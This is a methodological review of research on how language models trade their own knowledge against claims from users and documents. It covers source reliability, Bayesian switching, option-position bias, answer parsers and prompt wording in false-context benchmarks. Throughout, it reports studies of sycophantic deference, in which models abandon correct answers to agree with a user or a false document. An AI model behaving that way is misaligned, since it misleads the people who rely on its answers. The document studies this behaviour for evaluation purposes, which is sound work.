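Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, compared claims made by the user with the same claims attributed to documents. They tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on everyday knowledge questions and school mathematics problems. Each question had 13 versions, covering correct and incorrect claims from either source or both.

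Documents influenced language models more than users did in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. This count comes from a statistical model that compares how much a correct claim from each source improves the odds of a right answer, so it is only indirect evidence about false claims. In one comparison, language models kept 41% of their correct answers when a user contradicted them and 31% when a document did. They also accepted corrections slightly more often from documents (90%) than from users (87%).

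The wording favored documents in some prompts. On the everyday questions, users "think", "suppose" or "assume" that an answer is right, while documents could "state" or "indicate" it. A model that gives less weight to hedged claims would follow documents more often even if the source itself had no effect. When Li and colleagues used longer claims that repeated details from the question, the two sources had almost equal influence. Some of those claims still had hedges such as "from what I recall", so hedging alone does not always produce a gap.

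Llama models trained only to predict text were influenced more by users than by documents, while versions trained further to follow instructions were influenced more by documents. Li and colleagues suggest that this further training may lead models to favor authoritative sources.

Shapira and colleagues found a similar order in newer models, GPT-5.6 and Claude 5. Experts, reference works and other credible sources influenced answers more than a user's own belief did, but an unsupported claim had more influence when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. Lookup tool results were among the most influential sources. Most models responded nearly as strongly when the user only reported the tool's result, which the models could not verify.

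The researchers also had the user and an outside source support different wrong answers in the same prompt, then swapped the answers so that neither source always had the more believable one. When the models changed their answers, they more often switched to the one backed by the source that seemed more trustworthy. The user's opinion therefore doesn't automatically take priority, which it might if the models mainly tended to agree with users.

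### Recognizing a poor source

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) examines whether models use what they know about the quality of publications. Ahdritz and Kleiman had GPT-4o write documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and an anonymous conspiracy tract. In one example, a Britannica article gives an agency's annual budget as $11 billion, while a fan-fiction character recalls reading that it was $9.5 billion. Because the agency does not exist, models have no stored knowledge of its budget, so the test measures how they choose between sources. They answer in free text.

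When Britannica and fan fiction disagreed, OpenAI's o3 failed to give Britannica's figure only 2.8% of the time, compared with 24.3% for GPT-4o. But when the only relevant document was unreliable, o3 repeated the document's claim at least 99% of the time for each of the three unreliable sources in this task, even though the prompt included instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources and abstain if unsure. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but still repeated the claim 37% to 71% of the time.

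The models could identify the better sources when asked directly, so ignorance of source quality doesn't explain the failures. Preferring the better of two sources seems to be easier for them than rejecting a bad source when it is the only one. Without the instruction to abstain, repeating the bad source's figure could be reasonable, since a doubtful figure may be the best guess available.

The documents differed in style as well as label, so a model could have recognized the fan fiction from its dialogue alone. Ahdritz and Kleiman also inserted contradictory details into pairs of real news articles that were more alike in style, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable website. GPT-4o's error rate was 28.8% on these pairs and averaged 20.3% on the invented documents. The study's models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

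### When switching is reasonable

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can show when a model should give up its answer because a source disagrees. It requires knowing how confident the model was at first and how reliable the source is.

Suppose a model gives Jupiter a 70% chance of having the shortest day and each of the other three planets 10%. A source that is right 90% of the time says Saturn, and when this source is wrong, it is equally likely to name any of the three wrong options. If Saturn were the right answer, the source would name it 90% of the time. If any other planet were right, the source would name Saturn only a third of 10% of the time, or 3.3%. Multiplying each of the model's probabilities by the matching figure, then scaling the results to add up to 100%, gives:

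| Option | Before | Chance that the source says Saturn if this option is right | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 70% | 3.3% | 0.0233 | 19.4% |
| Saturn | 10% | 90% | 0.0900 | 75.0% |
| Earth | 10% | 3.3% | 0.0033 | 2.8% |
| Neptune | 10% | 3.3% | 0.0033 | 2.8% |

The model should switch to Saturn, even though Jupiter is correct. If the source were right only 50% of the time, the probability of Saturn would rise to 25%, and Jupiter would stay ahead at 58%. At 20% reliability, the probability of Saturn would fall to 7.7%, because a source that is right less often than random guessing among four options is slight evidence against whatever it names.

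The general rule is easier to write with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. If r is the source's reliability and n is the number of options:

```
new odds of the named option = old odds x (n - 1) x r / (1 - r)
```

At 90% reliability with four options, the multiplier is 27, which raises Saturn's odds from 1:9 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. When the model divides its remaining probability evenly among the other options, as it does here, it should switch only if the source is more reliable than the model is confident. A model that is 70% sure of Jupiter should switch if the source is right more than 70% of the time, but if it is 97% sure, it should switch only if the source is right more than 97% of the time.

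A benchmark made up entirely of wrong claims would penalize a model for following a source more reliable than itself. Suppose the model is 70% sure of its answer on each of 1,000 questions and is right on 700 of them, while the source is right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, always following the source would correct 270 of the model's 300 wrong answers and spoil 70 of its 700 right ones, raising accuracy from 70% to 90%. A conditioned adoption rate measured with false claims would cover only cases like those 70, so the model would score 100%, the worst possible result.

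### How models respond to stated reliability

Ravikiran and Vohra tested the same three levels of reliability. These were the conditioned adoption rates:

| Stated reliability of the source | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6% | 7.4% | 1.3% | 27.3% |
| 50% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 8.8% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 58.6% | 25.9% |

Gemma responded most like the model in the example, almost never following the least reliable source and usually following the most reliable one. Claude showed the same pattern, but less strongly. Qwen followed all three sources at about the same rate, which is hard to justify because a model should keep some answers when a source is 20% reliable but change them when it is 90% reliable. Some of these questions have up to ten options, in which case a source that is right 20% of the time does better than guessing.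 That could justify switching when the model is nearly undecided, but it wouldn't explain why Qwen didn't follow the more reliable sources more often.

GPT-5.4 also barely reacted to the source's stated accuracy, but it kept most of its correct answers, which looks good in a test of false claims. Its resistance could still be excessive, because it had answered only 46% of the questions correctly, and a source that really was right 90% of the time would have been far more reliable. However, the prompt gives no evidence for the 90% figure, and a source that does well on other questions may not do well on these, so a model could reasonably discount it. Without the models' original probabilities, nobody can calculate how many of the switches Bayes' rule would have supported.

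Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, estimated those probabilities by asking three small models, with two to three billion parameters, each question hundreds of times. They added hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (B)". On average, a hint multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by roughly the same factor whether the model was initially doubtful or fairly confident. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern too, but the size of the factor did not match the source's reliability. A professor's hint had the largest effect, while a friend's and a dog's had almost equal effects.

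In a further test on two of the models, the prompt stated how accurate the source was. With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance and should have no effect, and one that is never right should rule out the option it names. Both models became more likely to choose the suggested answer in either case. They moved away from an option when the hint said outright that it was wrong, so they could use explicit negative information. Gemma 4 31B's low rate for the source with 20% reliability suggests that larger models may handle such sources better.

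Models can also give too much weight to disagreement. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compared changes in models' confidence with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. Advice that opposed a model's first answer had 2.58 times the ideal effect, while advice that supported it had 1.1 times the ideal effect. This would raise adoption rates in a false-context benchmark even if a model judged the reliability of its sources perfectly.

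*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the reliability a source needed to help a model rose with the model's own competence. For each of the nine models tested, the same source could improve answers where the model was weak and worsen them where it was strong. None of the models did best with a rule based only on the source, such as always trusting experts.

Shapira and colleagues tested correct claims as well as false ones. On half the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the claim gave the right answer. Claude Opus 5 looked far less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting the user's suggestion 21% of the time compared with Sonnet's 78%. But it also adopted the suggestions of trustworthy sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Instructions that warned models only about deferring to users made them less responsive to other sources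 too.

Training can improve the balance between resisting incorrect claims and accepting correct ones, though the model may accept fewer correct claims. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on correct, incorrect and conflicting claims from users and documents. After training, the model kept 67% of its correct answers when a source contradicted them, up from 18%. When its own answer was wrong, it accepted 65% of correct suggestions, down from 92%.

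## Effects of option position, answer format and answer extraction

Experiments on false documents and their sources usually show each question's options in one fixed order and reduce every reply to a letter. Both choices can distort the results. A model that tends to pick A when unsure will look deferential if A is often the false answer the document supports, and a program that extracts the wrong letter from a reply can record a change of answer that never happened.

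### How a preference for a letter can pass for deference

Suppose a false document unsettles two models on 30% of their baseline-correct items. Neither model accepts the document's claim, but on these items both abandon their own answer and guess among the four letters. The first model guesses evenly. The second picks A 70% of the time and each of the other letters 10% of the time. Their conditioned adoption rates depend on where the target stands:

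| Position of the target | Guesses evenly | Favors A |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.30 x 25% = 7.5% | 0.30 x 70% = 21% |
| Always B | 0.30 x 25% = 7.5% | 0.30 x 10% = 3% |
| Each letter equally often | 7.5% | (21% + 3% + 3% + 3%) / 4 = 7.5% |

The second model looks almost three times as deferential as the first when the target is always at A, and less than half as deferential when it is always at B. Only the balanced design gives both models the same score, which is correct because the document affects them equally.

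Counting switches to distractors would be misleading here, although it can normally help separate deference from instability. With the target at A, the second model switches to the target on 21% of items and to each distractor on at most 3%. A persuasive document would produce the same pattern. Filler text with the same option order would expose the problem, provided that it disrupted the model's answers as often as the false document did.

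Balancing the whole question set doesn't quite balance the baseline-correct items. The second model also picks A more often when it guesses without a document, so its correct guesses are disproportionately on questions whose correct option is A, where the target can't be at A. If the model can answer 40% of the questions without guessing and guesses on the rest, it will be right on 82% of the questions whose correct option is A and on 46% of the others. The target is then at A on only 21% of its baseline-correct items, and its score falls from 7.5% to 6.8%. Researchers can avoid this small error by calculating a separate rate for each target position and averaging the four.

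### How large the bias is now

Most of the early evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. According to *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026), Zheng and colleagues attributed much of the bias to a preference for certain option letters, regardless of the answer beside them. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggested that order matters when a model is uncertain between its top choices, and Alzahrani and colleagues found that reordering the options could change models' benchmark rankings. *GYROval* (2026) cites performance drops of 13% to 75% from Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's work.

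Newer models show smaller effects, though they are not free of the bias. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, a different team from the one that compared users with documents, tested eight models on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. They put the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, C and D, and measured accuracy each time. These are the gaps in percentage points between the best and worst positions for seven of the models, all without extended reasoning:

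| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

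The models generally did best when the correct answer came first. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less biased, but the results for direct answers support this only loosely. The smallest model has the largest gap between positions and GPT-5.2 has one of the smallest, but Qwen3-235B has a larger gap than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 has a larger gap than its smaller predecessor.

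The second column shows the effect of putting five solved questions in the prompt before the real one. With these included, moving the correct answer from A to B lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by 56.9 points. The solved questions came from an existing collection, and Li and colleagues suggest that their correct letters may have been unevenly distributed. A false-context benchmark that includes solved questions therefore needs to balance their correct letters too.

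Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the gap in six of the eight models. The exceptions were GPT-5.2, whose gap stayed the same, and DeepSeek-V3.2, whose gap was already small. Many false-context studies ask for the letter alone, so the direct-answer column is the best guide to how much position could matter in them. The models Wang and colleagues tested on *MISLEADQA* include Qwen3-8B and a compressed version of Qwen3-32B, both with reasoning turned off.

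The bias is often larger in languages other than English. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, while Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's gap was at most 3.4 points in all five languages. The tests outside English used 1,425 questions for each position, so chance could produce a gap of a point or two, but not one of 20 points.

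Li and colleagues report that models with extended reasoning are nearly immune to position bias, based on tests of two DeepSeek models. Turning on the thinking mode flattened DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy across the four option positions, but DeepSeek-V4 had little bias left to remove because the comparison condition already used step-by-step prompting. The result is encouraging, but the test was narrow and did not directly test whether reasoning makes models less deferential.

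None of these tests included a false document, and a document could make letter preferences matter more. Ok and colleagues found that reordering mainly changes answers when a model's two leading options are close in probability. In the typical case, when a question whose answer changed with the order was compared with one whose answer didn't, the first had the smaller gap between its top two options about 85% of the time. If a document shifts some probability from Jupiter to Saturn without making Saturn the clear winner, the two options end up closer in probability, and the letters beside them could decide the answer.

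### Balancing the positions

Wang and colleagues balance the correct option and the target together. The correct option can stand at any of four letters and the target at any of the remaining three, which makes 12 ordered pairs:

```
correct A, target B    correct B, target A    correct C, target A    correct D, target A
correct A, target C    correct B, target C    correct C, target B    correct D, target B
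correct A, target D    correct B, target D    correct C, target D    correct D, target C
```

Wang and colleagues assigned the pairs after choosing which items to release. Within each group of questions, such as minimum wages on different dates, the number of items per pair varies by at most one. Each pair has about 80 of the 959 items.

Balancing the positions of the correct option and the target separately would be easier, but it can leave the target directly below the correct option too often. If researchers used only the pairs A and B, B and C, C and D, and D and A, with the correct option named first, each letter would hold the correct option a quarter of the time and the target a quarter of the time. However, the target would be directly below the correct option three-quarters of the time, compared with a quarter of the time when all 12 pairs are used equally. If a model tended to choose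 the option below the correct one by mistake, the benchmark would count this as deference.

The abstention option in *MISLEADQA* is always E, so the balancing does not cover it. A model's tendency to pick or avoid the last letter would therefore look like caution or reluctance to abstain. Moving "Insufficient information" to other positions on some items would show whether its position affects how often models choose it.

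Shuffling is especially important when a language model writes the questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek variants at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Nearly all of them put too few correct answers at D. If researchers kept such an order, D would hold a wrong option more often than the other letters and could hold more than its share of the targets. Removing the letters didn't solve the problem, because the models then put the correct answer first even more often.

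Ravikiran and Vohra spread their targets over the letters as evenly as the questions allowed, and they used the same options in the same order for the expert and for most people. A model's preference for a particular letter is therefore unlikely to explain much of the difference between those two results. It could still make individual answers unstable, which may matter more for their questions in Indian languages if those languages resemble the ones in which Li and colleagues found large position effects.

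### Rotating the options

Balancing spreads position effects over different questions. Rotation removes them within a single question, by moving every option along one place and returning the last one to the start. The planet question has four rotations:

```
A. Earth      B. Saturn     C. Jupiter    D. Neptune
A. Neptune    B. Earth      C. Saturn     D. Jupiter
A. Jupiter    B. Neptune    C. Earth      D. Saturn
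A. Saturn     B. Jupiter    C. Neptune    D. Earth
```

Across the four rotated orders, a model that knows the answer will reply C, D, A and B, while one that always replies A will have chosen a different planet each time. Rotation puts every option at every letter once but mostly keeps the same options next to each other, so Saturn comes directly before Jupiter in three of the four orders. Choosing four orders in which each option also comes directly before each of the others exactly once removes this pattern.

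Each option order needs its own no-context baseline, because otherwise researchers would count some changes caused by reordering as deference. Testing four rotations therefore takes eight requests per question instead of two, which would raise the number of responses for the whole of *MISLEADQA* from 46,032 to 184,128.

Rotations also reveal two different problems that simple letter counts mix together. Ok and colleagues call the first the flip rate, the share of questions on which a model's choice changes with the order. The second is how unevenly those changing answers fall on the letters. Consider two models that each pick A for 34% of all their answers over the four rotations:

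| | Questions whose answer changes with the order | A's share of the answers to those questions | A's share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% | 40% | 0.6 x 40% + 0.4 x 25% = 34% |
| Second model | 20% | 70% | 0.2 x 70% + 0.8 x 25% = 34% |

When a model picks the same option in every ordering, its answers are split evenly among the letters, 25% each, because that option appears in each position once. The first model mildly prefers A but changes its answer on most questions when the options are reordered. The second is usually stable, but strongly favors A when it isn't. In a false-context benchmark, balancing target positions across the letters would largely correct for the second model's bias. It would help less with the first model, because any added text might change its answers.

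The standard corrections also affect the two problems differently. One method estimates how much a model favors each letter regardless of the answer beside it, then divides the option probabilities by that preference. Another presents the options in one order and then in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities, and picks the option with the largest product. Suppose Jupiter gets 40% and Saturn 45% in the first order, and Jupiter gets 60% and Saturn 30% in the reverse. The products are 0.24 for Jupiter and 0.135 for Saturn, so the method picks Jupiter.

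Ok and colleagues compared these methods on 41 versions of open-weight models and 12 benchmarks. Each method roughly halved the effect of the correct answer's position on accuracy. But after dividing out the letter preference, almost as many answers changed with the order as before. Combining the two orders stabilized about a third of the answers that had changed. Some of these settled on a wrong option, so making answers more stable doesn't necessarily make them correct.

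Both corrections need the probability of each option. For models that return only text, *GYROval* regards reordering the options as the only workable remedy.

### Requiring a correct baseline in every order

Rotating the options can also make the no-context baseline a stricter test of what a model knows. A model that always picks A when it doesn't know the answer will be right when the correct option is A, but wrong in the other rotations. Requiring a correct answer in every rotation therefore removes guesses based on a letter and most random guesses.

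In Wang and colleagues' check of 200 *MISLEADQA* items, the three orders were the original and two rotations of A to D, with "Insufficient information" left at E. Under the original order, the models gave exactly the same answers as in the main experiment, so differences between runs played no part. The strict baseline left 45 to 68 items for each model. The table gives the averages over six models:

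| Items included | Order used to measure adoption | True passage about another case | False passage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in the original order | Original | 27.7% | 71.1% | 43.4 points |
| Correct in all three orders | Original | 18.4% | 55.3% | 36.9 points |
| Correct in all three orders | Average of the three | 17.6% | 57.9% | 40.4 points |

The strict baseline lowered adoption of the false passage by almost 16 points because it excluded items whose answers could change when the options were reordered. The models may have guessed some of these by letter and only partly known the answers to others. On the items that passed, adoption was 55.3% in the original order and 57.9% averaged across all three orders, so the original order was not inflating the rate for those items.

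In the main contrast, false passages still moved answers to the target about 40 percentage points more often than true passages about another case did (95% interval 34 to 47 points). The interval widens to 30 to 50 points when items that share source documents are treated as related. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the check for prompts that contained both a true and a false passage, so the effect of passage order has not been tested this way.

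### Letters, probabilities and written answers

Researchers can get an answer letter from a model in two main ways. They can let the model write a reply and look for the letter in it, or they can take the permitted letter with the highest probability at the start of the reply. The second method, constrained scoring, always produces a valid answer, even when the model would otherwise have written something else.

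Suppose a model has read the false passage about Saturn and is about to reply, "The passage is mistaken. Jupiter has the shortest day, so the answer is C." Its probabilities for the first word might be:

| First word of the reply | Probability | Share after excluding everything but letters |
|---|---|---|
| The | 97% | excluded |
| B | 2% | 67% |
| C | 1% | 33% |

Constrained scoring records B, the target, with an apparent probability of 67%. The written reply would have counted as resistance.

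Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the team that tested hints from dogs and professors) documented a failure of this kind in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, then asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. In one example, Qwen3-4B began by answering the quoted question instead, putting nearly all the probability on the letter A and about 0.0000000005% on the five permitted numbers combined. Constrained scoring rescaled the probabilities of those five numbers to total 100% and treated the result as a forecast.

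Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts scored 0.49 at identifying which questions a reader would get right, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.62 when Guo and colleagues started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" and read the next word instead. The quoted question's instruction to answer with a letter had caused the problem, because the Qwen3 models no longer started their replies with a letter when the researchers deleted it. A retrieved document can also contain questions and instructions, so a false-context benchmark built from real web pages could have the same problem.

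A simple safeguard is to add up the probabilities of the permitted answers before rescaling them. Guo and colleagues treat a typical total below one half as a warning. A result with a low total can still be useful. In another of their tests, the rescaled probabilities of "True" and "False" still helped to predict whether an answer was right. But when the total is low, researchers should compare the constrained answers with some written ones.

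Chat templates, the hidden markup that separates a user's message from a model's reply, can cause a related error by changing where the answer letter appears. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one model on MMLU with several combinations of prompt and scoring. In three combinations where the prompt and scoring were compatible, the model scored between 75.2% and 77.2%. In a fourth, which used a chat template but checked for the letter only at the first position of the reply, it scored 21.1%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing.

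Whether a model scores higher on its written answers or on the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters varies by model and benchmark. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and tried both methods on two of the benchmarks. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma 4 31B scored 45.7% on written answers and 86.6% on letter probabilities, while Qwen3.6 35B scored 85.9% on written answers and 59.2% on probabilities. On MMLU-CS, however, Qwen3.6 scored 57.0% on written answers and 80.0% on probabilities. A comparison of deference that used written answers for one model and probabilities for another could therefore reflect the method more than the models.

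Smaller formatting details also have some effect on scores. Guo and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 67.2% on MMLU with letters as option labels and 65.8% with numbers. They also cite Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that changing how the space before the answer letter was handled shifted accuracy by up to 11% and altered the ranking of models. A letter with a space before it can be a different token from the letter alone.

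### Parsers that read the wrong letter

A parser is a program that extracts the answer from a written reply. False documents make its job harder because a model that notices a conflict may mention both the document's answer and its own. Two common rules, taking the first option letter or the last, fail on different replies to the planet question:

| Reply | First letter | Last letter | Intended answer |
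|---|---|---|---|
| The passage supports B, but the answer is C. | B | C | C |
| C. The passage is wrong to choose B. | C | B | C |
| A. Earth, B. Saturn, C. Jupiter, D. Neptune. It is C. | A | C | C |

The model rejects the false document in the first two replies, but each rule would count one of them as deference. A model that explains its disagreement could therefore score worse than one that resists just as often but gives only the option letter.

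Berriche and colleagues found replies of the third kind on SECURE, one of the benchmarks they audited. A cybersecurity model called Primus-Merged often repeated the list of options or wrote an explanation instead of giving a letter, including on 950 of 1,072 questions in one task. The parser took the first option letter it found, which could be the A at the top of the repeated list. The model scored 48 percentage points below its peers.

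That gap compares Primus-Merged with the median of the other models, so it does not isolate the parser's effect. An eight-billion-parameter model like Primus-Merged might have scored lower anyway. SECURE also does not include a parser, so Berriche and colleagues had to reconstruct one.

Their results on RedSage-Bench are better controlled because they applied three rules to the same stored replies. The first rule requires the whole reply to match the answer, the second requires the reply to begin with it, and the third searches for an option letter using a text pattern:

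| Model | Whole reply matches | Reply begins with the answer | Pattern search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 8B | 10.8% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| Primus-Merged 8B | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.5% |

For half of the ten models, the three extraction rules gave scores within two points of each other. For the others, the choice of rule changed the score by 24 to 80 points. Primus-Merged usually gave the letter first and then kept writing, which the strictest rule counted as wrong. The choice of rule also affects scores outside cybersecurity. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, the same replies scored from 54.6% to 90.4% under three extraction rules.

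Errors of this kind can make a model look either more or less deferential. If a parser reads A from every reply, with or without a document, the baseline-correct items will be the quarter of questions whose correct option is A. The parser will read A for those questions again when the false document is added, so the conditioned adoption rate will be zero and the model will look perfectly resistant. But if the model repeats the options only when the prompt contains a document, the parser will read its baseline answers correctly and then record A for every question once the document is added. With balanced targets, about a quarter of the answers will appear to switch to the target.

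A parser can also find option letters in text that contains no answer. SecEval, one benchmark in the audit, limits replies to five tokens, but the service through which Berriche and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. The service rejected all 2,189 requests, and the parser searched the error messages for option letters. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% from accidental matches, and 81.4% with a limit of 16 tokens. RedSage-Bench stopped each reply at the first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6 before it had finished its preliminary reasoning. Qwen3.6 scored 0%, compared with 85.9% once it could finish.

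Ravikiran and Vohra cite Molfese and colleagues' *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025) among earlier studies showing that multiple-choice results depend on option labels and order, output limits, and answer extraction. Ravikiran and Vohra accept an explanation if it ends with a clear option letter, but treat a reply as invalid if it contains several incompatible letters and no final answer.

A language model can replace the parser. Berriche and colleagues had GPT-5.4 extract each answer and compare it with the correct one, and told it not to repair or infer an answer that the reply didn't state. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the same verdict on 99.6% of 437,508 replies. Human annotators judged GPT-5.4 right on 113 (94.2%) of 120 cases chosen to be difficult. Extraction is easier than deciding which of two conflicting claims is true, so a model may do it well even if false documents sometimes mislead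 it. But replies that mention two answers are among the hard cases, and false-context benchmarks probably produce more of them than ordinary tests do.

### Invalid answers and the range they leave

Some replies contain no usable answer, and benchmarks differ in how they treat them. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, calculates one score that accepts only answers in the requested format and another that also accepts answers in looser formats. It counts the rest as wrong. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) sends unreadable multiple-choice answers to a language model and leaves out any that remain unresolved.

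Leaving out invalid answers can greatly change a score. On one task in the cybersecurity audit, Gemma 4 31B gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right. It scores 100% under the benchmark's own rule, which leaves out invalid answers, but 0.2% if all the questions are counted.

The same choice affects Ravikiran and Vohra's comparison of models. They leave out invalid replies because these are neither correct answers nor switches to the target. Across the four kinds of source, invalid replies made up 11.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies, 0.2% of Gemma 4 31B's and none of GPT-5.4's or Qwen3-32B's. The excluded replies don't show which option the model would have chosen if it had given a readable letter.

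Suppose a model has 100 baseline-correct items. With the false claim in the prompt, it gives 11 invalid replies and 89 valid ones, of which 13 choose the target:

```
invalid replies excluded:               13 / 89         = 14.6%
no invalid reply hides a switch:        13 / 100        = 13.0%
every invalid reply hides a switch:     (13 + 11) / 100 = 24.0%
```

The reported rate of 14.6% is therefore compatible with anything from 13% to 24%. In general, if u is the share of invalid replies and r is the rate among the valid ones:

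```
lower bound = r x (1 - u)
upper bound = r x (1 - u) + u
```

Claude's invalid rate of 11.0% appears to cover all the questions, including those it first got wrong. If the rate was the same on baseline-correct items, Claude's reported deference rate of 14.2% has bounds of 12.6% and 23.6%. That would keep it above GPT-5.4, at 10.1%, and below Gemma, at 25.2%, before allowing for sampling error. But Claude answered 48.0% of the questions correctly at baseline, so if every invalid reply fell on a baseline-correct item, about 23% of those items would have invalid replies. The bounds would then be 10.9% and 33.9%, and Claude could be the most deferential of the four models.

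Invalid replies can distort low scores the most. Claude's rate of deferring to claims from another AI assistant was 1.3%, compared with 7.0% for GPT-5.4. But 11% of Claude's replies were invalid, and its rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 12.2% depending on how many of those would have deferred. The finding that Claude defers less than GPT-5.4 to another AI assistant therefore depends on how the invalid replies are counted.

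The upper bounds are extreme cases, and the pattern of invalid replies gives some reason to doubt them. Across all four models, 4.9% of replies were invalid with no added sentence and 5.4% with filler, but only 2.0% when the prompt said an expert had chosen the wrong option. The false claims were evidently not the main cause of invalid replies. If nearly all the invalid replies without an added sentence also came from Claude, they would make up almost a fifth of its baseline replies. Ravikiran and Vohra count invalid baseline replies as incorrect, so Claude may have known more of the answers than its baseline accuracy of 48.0% suggests, and its conditioned rate may be based on an unrepresentative sample of the questions it could answer.

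## Effects of prompt wording

A benchmark's score depends on the instructions around the question, even when the options are balanced and every answer is recorded correctly. Researchers can state or imply in the prompt whether the model should prioritize the document or its stored knowledge when the two disagree. A high adoption rate may then mean that the model followed instructions rather than that it was fooled.

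### Three ways to ask the planet question

With the false passage about Saturn and the same four options, each of these prompts sets a different task:

```
1. According to the passage, which planet has the shortest day?

2. Answer the question. Which planet has the shortest day?

3. Use the passage and your own knowledge.
   Which planet has the shortest day?
```

The first prompt asks what the passage claims, so Saturn is the right answer, as it would be in FaithEval. The second doesn't mention the passage, so the passage's purpose is unclear. The third lets the model use either source but gives no rule for choosing between them. A model that answered Saturn to the first prompt and Jupiter to the other two would have interpreted all three correctly. A benchmark that used only the first prompt and scored answers against the truth would still count that model as deferential.

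Researchers can measure the effect of such an instruction by changing nothing else. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) pairs prompts that contain the same false statement, such as London being the capital of France, and differ only in whether the model should follow the statement or its prior knowledge. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, made the same kind of comparison with five open-weight models and three sets of questions whose passages contradicted the true answer. The figures below are averages over all the models and sets:

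| Prompt | Gave the passage's answer | Gave the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | | 68.0% |
| Passage, with an instruction to answer strictly from it | 80.6% | |
| Passage, with a warning that it may mislead and an instruction to put the truth first | 57.9% | 25.8% |

The change of instruction lowered adoption from 80.6% to about 58%, so some of the original adoption was obedience to the prompt. But the models still often followed the passage when the prompt warned them against it, and a false-context benchmark should measure this kind of deference.

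Some models respond to a warning far more than others. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, took multiple-choice questions and false arguments from Farm and asked for the correct answer "based on the document". They then told the models to use their own knowledge "if the document appears to contain incorrect information". On one set of questions this cut the conditioned adoption rate by an average of 69.1% for GPT-4o and 20.1% for GPT-4o mini, but barely changed it for four open-weight models. (The paper's text gives these as percentage points, but GPT-4o's rates started between 28% and 56%, so they can't have fallen by 69 points.)

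In the simplest layout, GPT-4o's rate without the warning was 48.1% and Mistral 7B's was 54.6%. If the warning lowered GPT-4o's rate by the average amount in this layout, it would be about 15%, while Mistral's would still be near 55%. Adding this one sentence to the prompt could therefore widen the gap between the two models from 6.5 points to about 40.

### An instruction to check the passage

Lai and Huang found that an instruction meant to protect a model from false text can make it more deferential. In their benchmark, FutureBench (November 2026), models give free-text answers to 3,629 questions about events from 2020 to 2026. They answer without a passage and with matched true, false and open-ended passages.

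Gemini-3-Flash, the model that wrote the passages, labels each answer as the correct answer, the passage's false answer, an abstention or another error. No human checked these labels. GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of them on a sample of 200 answers and with 99.4% on a later set of 6,314.

The main comparison is between two prompts that both let the model abstain. "Baseline" instructs the model to use the passage and its own knowledge and, if they conflict, to give the answer it believes is correct. This prompt favors stored knowledge, so it is not neutral despite its name. "Verify" instructs the model to check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, and to abstain if it isn't. It also makes the passage "the primary basis" for the decision, but lets the model use its own knowledge to spot obvious contradictions.

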